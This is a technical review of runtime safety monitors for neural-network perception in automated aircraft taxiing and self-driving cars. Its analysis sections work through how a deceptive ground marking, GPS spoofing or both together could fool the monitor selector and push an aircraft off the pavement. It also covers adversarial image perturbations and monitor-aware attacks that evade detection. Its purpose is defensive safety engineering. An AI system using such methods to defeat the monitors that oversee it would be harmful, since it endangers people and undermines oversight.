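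The satellite monitor estimates cross-track error by adding up the aircraft's sideways GPS velocity over time. If the initial error is *y*₀ and the measured sideways velocity is *u*, the estimate at time *t* is *y*₀ + ∫*u* d*t*. Any mistake in *y*₀ stays in the estimate, and a steady velocity error of 0.02 metres per second adds 1.2 metres every minute. Cofer nevertheless rates this as the high-performance monitor and the preferred one.

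The computer vision monitor uses conventional edge and pattern detection to find the painted centreline. It can take a new measurement from each image, so its errors don't build up, but it needs visible paint. The system uses this monitor when GPS is unavailable or when the satellite monitor has the larger estimated error. The vision estimate also resets the satellite monitor's position, which removes the accumulated drift.

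The inertial monitor calculates position by integrating measured acceleration twice. A steady acceleration error *b* therefore produces a position error of ½*bt*² after time *t*. An error of 0.01 metres per second squared grows to half a metre after 10 seconds and 18 metres after a minute. The system uses this monitor only when it has neither GPS nor vision, and starts it from the best estimate that either last produced.

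The fourth monitor checks whether the camera image resembles the network's training images and does not estimate position. The system uses the result to decide whether the network may recover from a temporary intervention.

*Manifold for Machine Learning Assurance* (2020) describes a check of this kind in an aircraft taxiing prototype. A variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress images, turns each image into a short list of numbers *z*. Training pushes the numbers for familiar images towards a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of one. The confidence score is

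conf(*z*) = (∏ e^(−*z*ᵢ²/2))^(1/κ)

where κ is a scaling constant. If κ equals the length of the list, an image whose numbers are all 1 scores 0.61 and an image whose numbers are all 3 scores 0.01. The check ran in real time and flagged unusual images. It is itself a neural network, though, so it would be hard to verify to the standard that F3269 expects of a monitor. Deciding on recovery is a fairly safe job for such a component. If it wrongly lets the network resume, the position monitors are still there to intervene again.

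### Choosing a monitor and a command

A component called the monitor selector continually picks the position monitor with the highest confidence. This rule works well for faults that no attacker caused. If the satellite estimate is accurate to within 0.3 metres, and worn paint leaves the vision estimate accurate only to within 0.8 metres, the satellite estimate will usually be closer to the truth. If the receiver loses its satellites, the selector switches to vision and the aircraft can keep moving.

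Cofer presents the diversity of the monitors as a way to maximise availability. F3269's coverage formula reflects the same idea, as it requires only one working monitor at any point. With this approach, the system relies on one monitor at a time and does not require the others to agree.

A second component, the contingency manager, issues one of three commands. NORMAL leaves the network in charge, SLOW reduces the taxiing speed and HALT stops the aircraft. The choice depends on the aircraft's current position and on where it would come to rest if it braked. For an aircraft with cross-track error *y*, speed *v*, braking deceleration *a* and heading error *θ* away from the centreline, a simple prediction of the cross-track error at rest is

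*y* + (*v*²/2*a*) sin *θ*

In an example with invented figures, the wheels leave the pavement when the aircraft is 8 metres from the centreline. The contingency manager commands SLOW when the predicted stopping point is more than 4 metres from the centreline and HALT when it is more than 6. The aircraft is taxiing at 10 metres per second on a dry surface and, as before, needs 25 metres to stop. If it points 5 degrees away from the centreline, it drifts 2.2 metres sideways while stopping, so the manager commands SLOW once the aircraft is more than 1.8 metres off the centreline.

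Without SLOW, the predicted stopping point would move from 4 metres to 6 in 2.3 seconds. With SLOW, the aircraft spends 2.5 seconds braking to half its speed, and the predicted stopping point doesn't move during that time because the aircraft is already travelling along its stopping path. The point then moves outwards half as fast, taking another 4.6 seconds to reach 6 metres. HALT therefore comes after about 7 seconds instead of 2.3. Cofer says that in the extra time the network may improve its estimate or the monitor's uncertainty may fall, either of which could make a stop unnecessary.

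### What Collins proved

Collins generated the monitor selector and the contingency manager from formal specifications, along with proofs that the components satisfy those specifications. It also modelled the whole architecture in AADL, a modelling language for embedded systems, and checked it with a tool called AGREE. Each component in the model has a contract that guarantees certain properties of its outputs if its inputs meet certain assumptions. AGREE checks that the contracts are compatible and together imply the properties required of the whole system. Another tool, Resolute, links the safety argument to the same model.

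This method's strength depends on the assumptions at the edge of the model. For instance, a contract for the satellite monitor might guarantee that its estimate is within the stated uncertainty of the true position if the receiver's velocity is accurate to within 0.02 metres per second. The proof can then show that HALT always comes in time. If someone falsifies the satellite signal, the assumption is false, and the proof, though still correct, no longer applies to that aircraft.

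### Tests with badly trained networks

Collins deliberately trained networks badly to produce unsafe behaviour. It trained one only on morning images and used it to guide the aircraft at 16:00, and trained another only on afternoon images and used it at 12:00. Cofer reports that the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe in both cases. The slides illustrate individual runs and give no rates, so they are evidence that the mechanism can work, but they don't show how often it does.

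Fremont and colleagues' results suggest why these networks would fail. Training images taken in the morning probably never showed the aircraft's afternoon shadow. A shadow does not affect GPS velocity or an accelerometer, so the test made the network fail but left at least two of the monitors unaffected. It was a fair test of the system against poor training, but nobody tried to deceive the network or the monitors.

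*Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (2020) comes closer to an attack because it searched for damaging inputs. It tested a much smaller taxiing network, which had 32 internal units and read images shrunk to 8 by 16 pixels, along with its controller but without the Collins monitors. The paper suggests that a small network with coarse images may be harder to disrupt with small changes to pixels.

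Collins later applied run-time assurance to a collision avoidance system and again tested it with an "intentionally defective" network, as Cofer (2023) describes in the talk *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*. Cofer lists perception among the strengths of machine learning but also calls it the hardest application to verify.

Boeing has continued to work on automated taxiing. Boeing (2025) describes tests on a Cessna Caravan at a NASA site in California, with pilots on board who kept their hands largely off the controls. In Boeing's concept, pilots would constantly monitor the aircraft and its surroundings, as they do with an autopilot in flight. Boeing has also worked with EASA on the rules for a taxiing system with learned perception. An EASA (2025) conference agenda lists Dragos Margineantu, who worked on TaxiNet, among that project's presenters. Airbus completed a three-year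 project on automated ground operations after 500 hours on the tarmac, as Comoglio (2026) reported in *Airbus UpNext Completes Optimate Automated Ground Operations Campaign*.

### Analysis: a misleading marking on the ground

The Collins tests included no attacker, so we have to work out an attacker's effect by analyzing the published design. The figures in this analysis are invented, and the SLOW and HALT limits are the same as before.

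Suppose an attacker has designed a marking that makes the network misjudge the centreline, and has put it on the pavement. Not every mark would do this. Fremont and colleagues added a simulated tyre mark to their runway and dropped it because it had a negligible effect, but they hadn't designed it to mislead the network.

If the marking misleads only the network, the satellite monitor measures the drift and the contingency manager commands SLOW and then HALT. The attack therefore trips the monitor but does not cause a missed detection.

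The outcome is worse if the computer vision monitor also classifies the marking as a centreline. That monitor views the same pavement and may use the same camera. Fresh paint has sharp edges, so the monitor may assign higher confidence to the false line than to the worn real one. The table shows an aircraft passing a false line 2.5 metres to the right of the true centreline. The satellite monitor's uncertainty grows by 0.02 metres per second.

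| Moment | True position | Vision estimate | Satellite estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the marking | Centred | Centred, ± 0.8 m | Centred, ± 0.5 m |
| Marking comes into view | Centred | 2.5 m left, ± 0.2 m | Centred, ± 0.5 m |
| Vision resets the satellite monitor | Centred | 2.5 m left, ± 0.2 m | 2.5 m left, ± 0.2 m |
| Aircraft has moved onto the false line | 2.5 m right | Centred, ± 0.2 m | Centred, ± 0.3 m |
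| Marking ends | 2.5 m right | 2.5 m right, ± 0.8 m | Centred, ± 0.4 m |

The satellite signal is genuine throughout, but the satellite monitor's position estimate ends up 2.5 metres off because the reset gave it a false starting point and accurate velocities preserve that error. In the last row, the vision monitor is tracking the real line again, but the selector uses the satellite estimate because it has higher confidence. With these figures, the selector keeps using it for another 20 seconds. If GPS and vision both dropped out in that time, the inertial monitor would start from the same false position.

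An error of 2.5 metres is more than the 2 metres between the HALT limit and the edge of the pavement. If the network steers further right, the HALT command comes when the predicted stopping point appears to be 6 metres from the centreline. That point is really 8.5 metres away, so the wheels leave the pavement. If the network steers back to the true centreline, the monitor places the aircraft 2.5 metres to the left of it. That is more than half of the deviation that triggers a SLOW command, although the aircraft is correctly positioned.

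A check before each reset would help, though Cofer's slides don't include one. When the marking comes into view, the two estimates differ by 2.5 metres but their uncertainties add up to only 0.7 metres, so one estimate must be wrong and the system should not reset. However, the comparison doesn't show which monitor is right, so the cautious response is to slow down or stop, which means the attacker forces a trip instead.

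A false line that diverges gradually could pass this check many times, with a small correction at each reset, so the designer would also have to limit the total correction. A satellite monitor with a normal drift of up to 0.02 metres per second shouldn't need more than 1.2 metres of correction in a minute.

### Analysis: a false satellite signal

Interference with satellite navigation is already a practical concern in aviation. AVweb's *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals* (2026) lists GPS interference among the risks that the two agencies have agreed to share more information about.

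The Collins monitor has some protection against false position signals because it uses velocity. If a false signal shifted the reported position by a fixed amount, the monitor would register at most a brief jump in velocity. But a false position that keeps moving sideways implies a false velocity. At 0.2 metres per second, the position error reaches 4 metres after 20 seconds, and an aircraft rolling exactly along the centreline gets a SLOW command. After 30 seconds it would get HALT.

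The network reads only the camera, so it continues to steer correctly when the satellite signal is false. The false signal alone therefore causes a trip but does not push the aircraft off the pavement. It could hide a real error only if the network made one during the same period.

The resets help the defender here. Suppose the satellite monitor starts with an uncertainty of 0.3 metres, and vision has an uncertainty of 0.8 metres because the paint is worn. After 25 seconds the satellite monitor's uncertainty exceeds vision's, so vision takes over and removes the false error, too late to prevent SLOW but early enough to prevent HALT. If fresh paint lowers vision's uncertainty to 0.4 metres, it takes over after 5 seconds, when the false error is only 1 metre, and neither SLOW nor HALT is triggered. At an intersection without visible markings, vision cannot take over, and the aircraft stops.

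Confidence is a poor guide in this case because it describes how precise a signal seems, and a strong false signal can seem very precise. The satellite monitor's stated uncertainty keeps growing at the rate its designers calculated for a receiver getting genuine signals, while the real error grows ten times as fast.

Many vehicles combine their sensors into one estimate, but this does not necessarily solve the problem. *Drift with Devil* (Shen, 2020) examines a production-grade system of this kind for self-driving cars, which people generally believed could resist false GPS signals. Shen found that a false signal could take over the combined estimate and send the car off the road or onto the wrong side. The Collins selector instead picks one estimate and ignores the rest.

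### Analysis: both attacks together

The two attacks are more dangerous together because each removes the obstacle to the other. If a marking leads the network to the right at 0.3 metres per second while a false satellite signal adds an apparent movement to the left at the same rate, the satellite monitor registers no sideways movement. The attacker has to keep the two movements closely matched, which is much harder than carrying out either attack alone.

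If the marking does not affect the vision monitor's estimate, that monitor correctly measures the growing error throughout, with an uncertainty of 0.8 metres. The selector still uses the satellite monitor for 25 seconds because it reports a lower uncertainty. By then the aircraft is 7.5 metres from the centreline. The selector then switches to the vision monitor and the contingency manager commands HALT, but the aircraft drifts another 0.75 metres while stopping and leaves the pavement.

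The inertial monitor is the hardest of the three position monitors to falsify from outside, because it needs no signal and no view of the ground. The Collins design ranks it last, which makes sense for accidental faults because its error grows fastest. But if it started from a correct position and velocity, it would be wrong by only about half a metre after 10 seconds, when the attack has already moved the aircraft 3 metres. Against deliberate deception, the number of independent measurements matters more than the precision of the best one, so a designer worried about attackers could run the inertial monitor all the time and compare it with the selected monitor over the last 10 seconds or so. Its starting values would have to come from before the deception began, or it would contain the same error.

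### What SLOW changes for an attacker

SLOW makes a forced trip less disruptive. An aircraft at half speed takes 200 seconds to cover a kilometre instead of 100, which delays the aircraft behind it but is much better than stopping on a runway. However, a smaller deception is enough to trigger the first intervention. With the limits used here, a false error of 4 metres slows a centred aircraft, while stopping it takes 6 metres.

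The extra time is also less useful against an attacker. An accidental fault may pass while the aircraft is moving slowly, for example if a cloud covers the sun and the shadow fades. But an attacker's marking stays in place, and the aircraft takes twice as long to get past it at half speed. If the deception continues to affect the selected monitor, SLOW only delays HALT.

The check for familiar images partly determines whether the aircraft can start moving again. If the marking makes the image unusual, the check may prevent recovery for as long as the marking is in view, and someone has to move the aircraft. If the check accepts the image as familiar, the network may regain control and repeat its mistake. An airport could limit the damage by recording where trips happen. If two aircraft halt at the same spot within an hour, the airport has good reason to inspect the pavement there before another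 arrives.

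## Taxiing experiments with monitors that read the neural network or its images

Three of the four Collins monitors measured the aircraft's position without using the neural network. Other researchers have tried to judge the network's estimate from its internal signals or from the camera image. Such a monitor needs no extra sensor and works wherever the camera works. The taxiing experiments below used versions of TaxiNet, and none put a monitor on a real aircraft.

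### Replacing the network with a table of its errors

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, wanted to calculate how likely TaxiNet is to steer an aircraft off the taxiway. The camera and the network are too complicated for direct formal analysis, so they replaced both with a table of error probabilities. They divided the aircraft's sideways position into five bands, from far left to far right, and its heading into three: left, straight and right. Then they ran the network on 11,108 images from their industrial partner and counted how often it chose each band. For a true state *s* and an estimated state *ŝ*, the probability in the table is

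α(*s*, *ŝ*) = (images of *s* that the network reads as *ŝ*) / (all images of *s*)

In 7,035 of the images, for example, the aircraft was pointing straight along the taxiway. The network read 4,748 of these as straight, 2,139 as left and 148 as right, which gives probabilities of 67.5%, 30.4% and 2.1%. It recognised a left heading 95.7% of the time but a right heading only 51.6% of the time, perhaps because of the camera's position.

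The table is then used in a Markov chain, a model in which the chance of each next state depends only on the present state. At every step, the model draws an estimated position and heading from the table. A simple controller then goes straight, turns left or turns right, and a wrong turn moves the aircraft one band sideways. The run fails if the aircraft gets more than 8 metres from the centreline or turns more than 35 degrees away from it. A program called PRISM calculates the probability of failure in less than a tenth of a second. The size of the network doesn't affect the calculation time, because the table stays the same size.

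### A guard that checks neuron values

Păsăreanu and colleagues added a guard that checks the network's neuron values for patterns that accompany bad estimates, meaning those wrong by more than 1 metre or more than 5 degrees. They found the patterns by running Prophecy, a tool that learns decision trees, on a separate set of 5,554 images. One pattern consisted of eight conditions on neuron values. It matched 755 of the images, and the network's estimate was bad on all of them.

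On the main set, the guard passed 9,125 of the 11,108 images (82.1%) and rejected the rest. The network chose the correct position band for 65.8% of the images that passed, compared with 62.4% of the full set, and the correct heading band for 76%, compared with 70%. The rejected images included 840 for which the network had chosen the correct heading band.

The paper plots the resulting probabilities on a graph. Working through the chain with the paper's published tables shows that, without the guard, an aircraft that starts on the centreline and takes 30 steps has about a 21% chance of leaving the taxiway. The guard reduces this to about 14%, and reduces the chance of turning too far from about 25% to 13%. The model of the aircraft is very coarse, so the improvement matters more than the absolute values.

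The improvement is also uneven. The most dangerous position errors are those in which the aircraft is off to one side and the network reads it as centred:

| True position | Read as centred, all images | Read as centred, images that passed | Misreadings that the guard rejected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Far left | 38.2% | 31.5% | 48 of 152 |
| Left | 62.7% | 55.6% | 480 of 1,686 |
| Right | 33.9% | 36.9% | 50 of 1,119 |
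| Far right | 24.0% | 23.2% | 32 of 151 |

The guard rejected 17.9% of all images, so a guard that discarded images at random would catch about 17.9% of these errors too. The real guard caught 21% when the aircraft was on the far right, barely better than random, and 4.5% when it was in the right band, much worse than random. Some of those errors may be small ones near the edge of a band, which the rules were not designed to catch. But the guard also let through 119 of the 151 images in which "far right" was misread as "centred", an error that skips a whole band.

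### How often the guard aborts

When an image fails the check, the system reads the camera again. If *M* images fail in a row, it aborts or goes into a safe mode, so *M* serves as a trigger threshold. Păsăreanu and colleagues set *M* to 10 in their model.

If each image fails independently with probability 0.179, the chance of aborting at any one step is 0.179 to the power *M*. Over 30 steps, the chance of at least one abort is

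1 − (1 − 0.179^*M*)^30

| Failures in a row before an abort (*M*) | Chance of an abort in 30 steps, independent failures | Chance if an attacker makes every image fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 99.7% | 100% |
| 3 | 16% | 100% |
| 5 | 0.55% | 100% |
| 10 | About one in a million | 100% |

If failures are independent, requiring a few more readings before an abort turns a useless system into one that rarely stops without cause. The extra readings only delay the abort if an attacker can make every image fail. Increasing *M* from 3 to 10 does not make the attack harder if the failures are caused by an object on the pavement that stays in view.

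Even without an attacker, failures on successive pictures are probably not independent. Two pictures taken a fraction of a second apart show the same paint and shadow from nearly the same angle, so if the first fails, the second probably will too. The real abort rate could therefore be far above one in a million, and aborts would cluster at particular places and times of day.

### What the probabilities assume

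Păsăreanu and colleagues assume that the images in the data set are independent samples of what the camera will see in service, and that the distribution of images does not change over time. They call relaxing these assumptions "a challenging but important task for future research."

Some of the same researchers then showed how much the second assumption matters. In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025), TaxiNet estimated the heading band correctly in 91.25% of bright images but only 53.87% of dark ones. A table built from equal numbers of both would show about 73%, which is too low for a bright run and too high for a dark one. The researchers instead built one table for each condition and chained the tables together. They also derived rules that bound the probability of failure for any order of bright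 and dark stretches, even one chosen by an adversary, as long as every stretch matches one of the tables.

No such bound covers an attacker who chooses the images. In the Markov chain, three wrong readings in a row can take an aircraft from the centreline off the taxiway. With errors drawn from the table, the chance that this happens in the first three steps is about 0.9%, or 0.4% with the guard. If an attacker can cause all three errors with images that pass the guard, the chance is 100%. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026) makes the general point that a bound based on error rates requires errors to occur at random, and an adversary's errors do not.

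### Random and worst-case image disturbances

*Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* allows a direct comparison between random and chosen errors. Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer simulated a Cessna taxiing at 5 metres per second, steered once per second by the very small network that reads images of 8 by 16 pixels. In 400 runs without disturbances, from varied starting points, the aircraft was never more than about 1 metre from the centreline after 20 seconds.

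They then let a search program alter the images, with a limit on how much any pixel could change. At each step, a verification tool calculated the alteration that would shift the steering command furthest in a given direction, and the program searched for a sequence of these alterations that would take the aircraft more than 10 metres from the centreline. When each pixel could change by up to 2% of the brightness range, the aircraft never got more than 5 metres from the centreline. It stayed within 10 metres at a limit of 2.7%, but went beyond 10 metres after 26 steps at 2.8% and after 11 steps at 4%.

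For comparison, they replaced the verification tool with random disturbances, sampling 5,000 at each step and keeping the one with the largest effect. With a limit of 3.5%, the random disturbances never moved the aircraft more than 5 metres from the centreline, while those calculated by the tool drove it off in 21 steps.

Simple arithmetic explains most of the gap. Suppose the steering command depends equally on all 128 pixels and each pixel may change by *δ*. If the changes go up or down at random, most cancel out, and the typical total is √128 × *δ*, or about 11*δ*. In the worst case, every change pushes the command the same way and the total is 128*δ*. The largest total from 5,000 random tries is usually a little under four times the typical one, or about a third of the worst case. The gap widens with image size. For a colour image of 360 by 200 pixels, which contains 216,000 values, the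 worst case is about 465 times the typical random total.

Random noise can still cause failures if there is enough of it. *SAVER* (2024), which presents a toolbox for testing neural networks by sampling, describes a TaxiNet experiment with random noise on every pixel. The aircraft started 5 metres off the centreline, and its probability of getting within 1 metre of the line in the next 100 metres was below 90%. Testing with random noise can therefore reveal a weak network, but passing such a test is little evidence that a network can withstand an attacker, because the disturbances an attacker would choose are too rare to turn up by chance.

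Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer altered the pixels directly, with full knowledge of the network, which is much easier than getting the same effect with something on the ground. Their search is still useful to a defender because it showed that the network was easier to mislead while the aircraft was crossing the gaps between the centreline's dashes, a weakness that ordinary test runs had not exposed. They suggested studying whether a second camera on the left wing would help.

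### A detector trained on system failures

A monitor that flags large estimation errors can raise false alarms and miss dangerous errors. A large error may do no harm if the controller soon corrects it, while a small error near the edge of the runway may be fatal. Gupta, Chakraborty and Bansal (2023), in *Detecting and Mitigating System-Level Anomalies of Vision-Based Controllers*, therefore trained a detector to recognise images that lead the aircraft to leave the runway, whatever the size of the estimation error.

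To get examples, they used reachability analysis, which finds every starting state from which a system will end up somewhere unsafe. They covered a stretch of runway with a grid of about a million combinations of position and heading, rendered the camera image at each one in a flight simulator, and recorded how TaxiNet would steer. They then calculated which states would lead the aircraft off the runway within 8 seconds, and counted any image from those states as a failure image. They repeated this for three runways, two times of day and two kinds of cloud cover, and trained an image classifier on 240,000 labelled pictures.

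They tested the classifier at an unfamiliar time of day, on the same three runways and on two new ones. It flagged between 90% and 97% of the failure images (its recall) and classified between 90% and 98% of all images correctly. It had also learned to recognise some specific causes of failure. For example, TaxiNet sometimes mistook other runway markings for the centreline, and the classifier flagged many images with such markings.

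In *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal (2024) extended this work with a guarantee about recall. They ran the classifier on a separate set of failure images and chose a threshold that caught 99.5% of them. The detector flags any image to which the classifier gives at least a 1.9% chance of failure, instead of the usual 50%. If future failure images come from the same distribution, the detector will catch at least 99.5% of them.

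| Threshold | Mean recall | Mean accuracy | Accuracy at San Francisco, clear sky |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Usual 50% | 98.0% | 94.3% | 84.8% |
| Set on familiar conditions | 99.2% | 89.8% | 72.3% |
| Reset with samples from the test conditions | 99.5% | 87.3% | 67.0% |

The higher recall brings more false alarms. At San Francisco, the detector with the last threshold was wrong on about a third of the images. It caught 99.9% of failure images, so almost all of its errors were false alarms on safe ones. An attacker can easily trip a system that raises the alarm at a 1.9% suspicion, because a safe image only has to be made to look slightly doubtful.

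The guarantee also needs the same assumption as the Markov chain. Chakraborty and colleagues say that it does not strictly apply to new runways, and mean recall fell slightly short of 99.5% until they added samples from the test conditions. A defender can collect samples from a new airport, but usually not from an attack that hasn't happened yet. Results from one test runway suggest that the detector would probably do poorly against such an attack. Yellow lines on that runway confused TaxiNet, and the detector was poor at predicting those failures because none of the runways in its training set had yellow lines.

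### The two fallbacks

Chakraborty and colleagues tried two fallbacks. The first takes position and heading from another source, such as GPS, whenever the detector flags an image. In the simulation, this source was the true state with random noise added, and the fallback greatly reduced the number of starting states that led to failure. The arrangement is odd, however, because an aircraft with a satellite position good enough to steer by could compare it with the network's estimate all the time, as the Collins system did. Here the aircraft uses GPS only when the detector flags an image, so it won't use the better measurement if a deceptive image gets past the detector.

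The second fallback slows the aircraft by 0.01 metres per second for each flagged image, and the network resumes normal control at the first image that the detector accepts. The share of starting states that led off the runway fell from 25.75% to 18.24% in the 2023 version and to 14.83% in the 2024 version, a reduction of 42%. In some of the remaining states, no controller could keep the aircraft on the runway, because it is already close to the edge and pointing outwards.

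The detector slowed the whole system from 33 images per second to 25. At 5 metres per second, the aircraft therefore rolls 20 centimetres between images instead of 15, which is a small increase. The gentle braking is more of a concern. At 25 flagged images per second, the aircraft slows by 0.25 metres per second every second, so it needs 20 seconds and 50 metres to stop. The 2024 analysis covers only 10 seconds, after which the aircraft would still be moving at 2.5 metres per second. The fallback may therefore only delay some of the failures it seems to prevent.

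If someone briefly trips the detector, this fallback slows the aircraft a little and then lets it carry on. A deceptive marking that stays in view for 20 seconds can still bring the aircraft to a halt. The detector is also a neural network, so it would be hard to assure as an F3269 monitor.

### Why two readers of one image fail together

The rate at which dangerous errors get past a monitor is the network's error rate multiplied by the monitor's miss rate on those particular errors. Suppose a network makes a dangerous error on 1 image in 100, and its monitor misses 1 failure in 50. If the two were independent, a dangerous error would get through on 1 image in 5,000. But when both work from the same image, whatever misled the network has also reached the monitor, and the monitor's miss rate on those errors can be anything up to 100%.

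Gupta and colleagues saw this happen without an attacker. As an alternative to their detector, they trained five versions of TaxiNet from different random starting points and treated disagreement among them as a warning. For some positions, all five confidently agreed on a wrong answer. The design in He and Schumann's *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* is exposed to the same problem. Its F3269-style monitor can switch from one taxiing network to another before it resorts to the fallback. One network was slightly biased on one side of the centreline, and the other made substantial errors far out on the opposite side, so switching makes sense for ordinary errors. But both networks get their images from the camera, so a marking that deceives one may deceive the other.

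Recent experiments on other machines gave similar results. *Lost in Fog* (2026) examines driving models that produce both a path for the car and a written explanation. An alarm based on changes in the explanation caught 78.7% of unsafe events when the camera image had mild noise, with false alarms on 4.1% of normal samples. Under severe noise, which also made the driving worse, it caught only 63.3%, and false alarms rose to 27.1%. The test compared each noisy image with a clean copy, which a car on the road wouldn't have, so a practical alarm would probably do worse.

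*Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) reports a test of a monitor that checks whether a robot's actions match its written plan. When the testers swapped the objects named in the plan, the monitor caught every case at a false alarm rate of 5%. When they altered the camera image, it caught only 8.5% to 38% of cases, depending on the alteration, even at a false alarm rate of 10%. This is plausibly because the plan and the action both came from the altered image, so they still matched.

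A monitor on the image makes an attack harder, because the attacker has to deceive two components instead of one, and it may well stop an attacker who doesn't know about it. But in the same experiment, an attack on the text that took the monitor into account reduced detection at the 5% false alarm rate from 100% to 1.7%. A safety case therefore has to cover attackers who might know how the monitor works.

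The errors a monitor can catch also depend on what it checks. In a study of runway detection, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, distinguish three kinds of monitor. The first uses other sensors to check that the aircraft is within its intended operating conditions, the second checks whether the image resembles the training data, and the third looks for signs of failure inside the network or in its output. They class adversarial images as errors that can occur even when the conditions and the image appear normal, which leaves the third kind to catch them. However, that kind of monitor is tied to one network and relies on internal signals produced by the altered image itself.

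A monitor can avoid this dependence without an added sensor. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, by Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, describes a TaxiNet monitor designed on the assumption that the network's estimates could be arbitrarily wrong. The monitor ignores the image and follows the sequence of estimates. Each estimate determines a steering command, and each command moves the aircraft in the model in a known way, so the monitor can work out where the aircraft is from where it started. It trips before a command would take the aircraft off the taxiway or turn it too far. The simplest version has seven states, one for each safe combination of position and heading that the aircraft can reach.

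Within the model, no choice of images can cause a missed detection. An attacker can still force a trip by misleading the network until it is about to steer the aircraft off the taxiway. Ordinary errors also cause trips, with a probability that approached 100% as the run got longer, though more slowly for a more accurate network. On a real taxiway, wind and uneven brakes would move the aircraft in ways that the commands don't account for, so the monitor's estimate of the aircraft's position would drift, much as the Collins inertial monitor's did. The monitor would need a measurement of the outside world that doesn't come from the same image to correct the drift.

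## Perception Simplex, a verified obstacle check beside a learned detector

A lidar can measure the outside world without relying on the camera. It sends out laser pulses and times their reflections to find the distance to the surface each pulse hits. *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) uses a lidar to guard the perception of self-driving cars. Lui Sha, who developed the original Simplex architecture, is a co-author.

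In Perception Simplex, a learned detector finds obstacles and classifies them, for example as cars, cyclists or pedestrians. A much simpler algorithm uses lidar data to check only whether something solid is in the way. If it finds an obstacle that the learned detector missed and that the car might hit, the car brakes. The simple algorithm is the core of the monitor, and braking is the fallback.

The researchers chose this kind of error after reading the official reports on four fatal crashes of cars under automated control. In three, the system failed to detect a truck, a trailer or a crash barrier ahead. In the fourth, it kept changing its classification of a pedestrian and eventually ignored the person.

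Avoiding a collision takes much less information than driving does. The car has to know that an obstacle exists, but not what it is. It also needs the distance to the obstacle's nearest edge. If it underestimates that distance, it brakes early, but if it overestimates the distance, it may hit the obstacle. The monitor can also ignore anything completely hidden behind another obstacle, because a car that avoids the nearer one won't reach the one behind it. These simplifications reduce each obstacle to a line on the road that the car must not cross.

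### How the algorithm finds an obstacle

The lidar on the car's roof has a vertical stack of lasers, each pointing at a slightly different angle. In one direction, the lowest laser hits the road nearest the car and the higher ones hit it further away. The algorithm, an existing one called Depth Clustering, works upwards through these points and calculates the slope of the line between each pair of neighbours:

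*α* = arctan(|Δ*z*| / |Δ*x*|)

Here Δ*z* is the difference in height and Δ*x* the difference in horizontal distance. On a flat road every slope is zero. The algorithm marks the point as part of an obstacle if the slope changes by more than a threshold, which the researchers set at 10 degrees.

Suppose the lidar is 2 metres above the road and a crate stands 21 metres away. One laser hits the road at 20 metres. The next hits the crate 9 centimetres above the road. The slope between these two points is about 5 degrees, too small a change to count. The laser above that hits the crate at 28 centimetres. The line between the two points on the crate is vertical, so the slope jumps from 5 degrees to 90 and the algorithm detects the crate.

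This always works for a vertical surface on flat ground that is tall enough for two lasers to hit. If the slope from the road to the first point on the obstacle is *α*, the two changes in slope are *α* and 90° − *α*. These add up to 90°, so at least one of them is 45° or more, well above the threshold. The researchers extended the argument to sloping surfaces, obstacles with a gap beneath them, inclined roads and small errors in the measured distances. The analysis gives a minimum height at each distance, above which the algorithm is certain to detect an obstacle. *Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (2022) contains an earlier version of this analysis.

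The guarantee holds under three conditions. Every pulse must return a measurable reflection from the first solid surface it hits within range. The obstacle must be too wide to fit between two neighbouring pulses, which for one commercial lidar means about 17 centimetres at 75 metres. And at least one pulse must hit the ground in front of the obstacle. On the same lidar, the first ground point is 6.7 metres away, so anything closer needs another sensor.

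Weather affects the first condition. The researchers' rule of thumb is that haze cuts the lidar's range to a tenth and dense fog cuts it to a hundredth.

### The speed limit and the brakes

As in the taxiing example, the car also needs room to stop. With a reaction time *L* for the monitor, the stopping distance is *vL* + *v*²/2*a*. Setting this equal to *D*, the distance at which detection is certain minus a safety margin, gives the highest safe speed:

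*v* = √((*aL*)² + 2*aD*) − *aL*

In the researchers' simulator, the car braked at 7.5 metres per second squared, and the obstacle was the rear of a saloon car, 0.75 metres high. The formula gave a limit of 17.71 metres per second (64 kilometres per hour), which corresponds to a *D* of only about 21 metres, although the lidar's nominal range was 100 metres. The researchers assumed a reaction time of 10 milliseconds, but the worst times they measured for the two parts of the monitor add up to 48 milliseconds. Using that figure would lower the limit only slightly, to about 17.4 metres per second.

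The monitor brakes for an obstacle only if the learned detector has not reported it. If the detector has reported it, the monitor leaves the response to the driving software, even if that response ends in a collision. Bansal and colleagues give the example of a deer that jumps into the road. Hitting the deer may be better than swerving into traffic, and the monitor cannot determine which is better. The guarantee therefore covers stationary obstacles that the detector misses, but not bad decisions about obstacles it reports.

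### Tests on recorded and simulated drives

The researchers tested the algorithm on 16 clear-weather scenes from Waymo's public recordings of real traffic. The scenes contained 98,224 labelled obstacles, counting each one again in every lidar scan. Of these, 7,565 were far enough away for the algorithm and posed a risk of collision. An automatic comparison confirmed that the algorithm had detected 7,402 of them. The researchers inspected the other 163 by hand and concluded that it had detected those too. In 153 cases the human-drawn label was larger than the obstacle or out of place, and in the other 10 the algorithm had split one vehicle into two.

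Zero misses is a good result, but many of these cases are the same few vehicles in successive scans, so it is weak evidence about very rare failures. The geometric argument is stronger evidence, as long as its conditions hold.

In the simulator, a car approached a stationary vehicle at one of eight speeds from one of ten distances. The researchers ran each combination ten times in three configurations, for 2,400 runs in total. In the first, the driving software worked normally. In the second, the car braked from the start, which shows the best that braking could achieve. In the third, the researchers deleted the obstacle from the learned detector's output, so avoiding a collision depended on the monitor. Below 17.71 metres per second, the outcomes with the monitor matched those of immediate braking. Above that speed, the car collided more often with the monitor than with immediate braking,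 as the theory allows.

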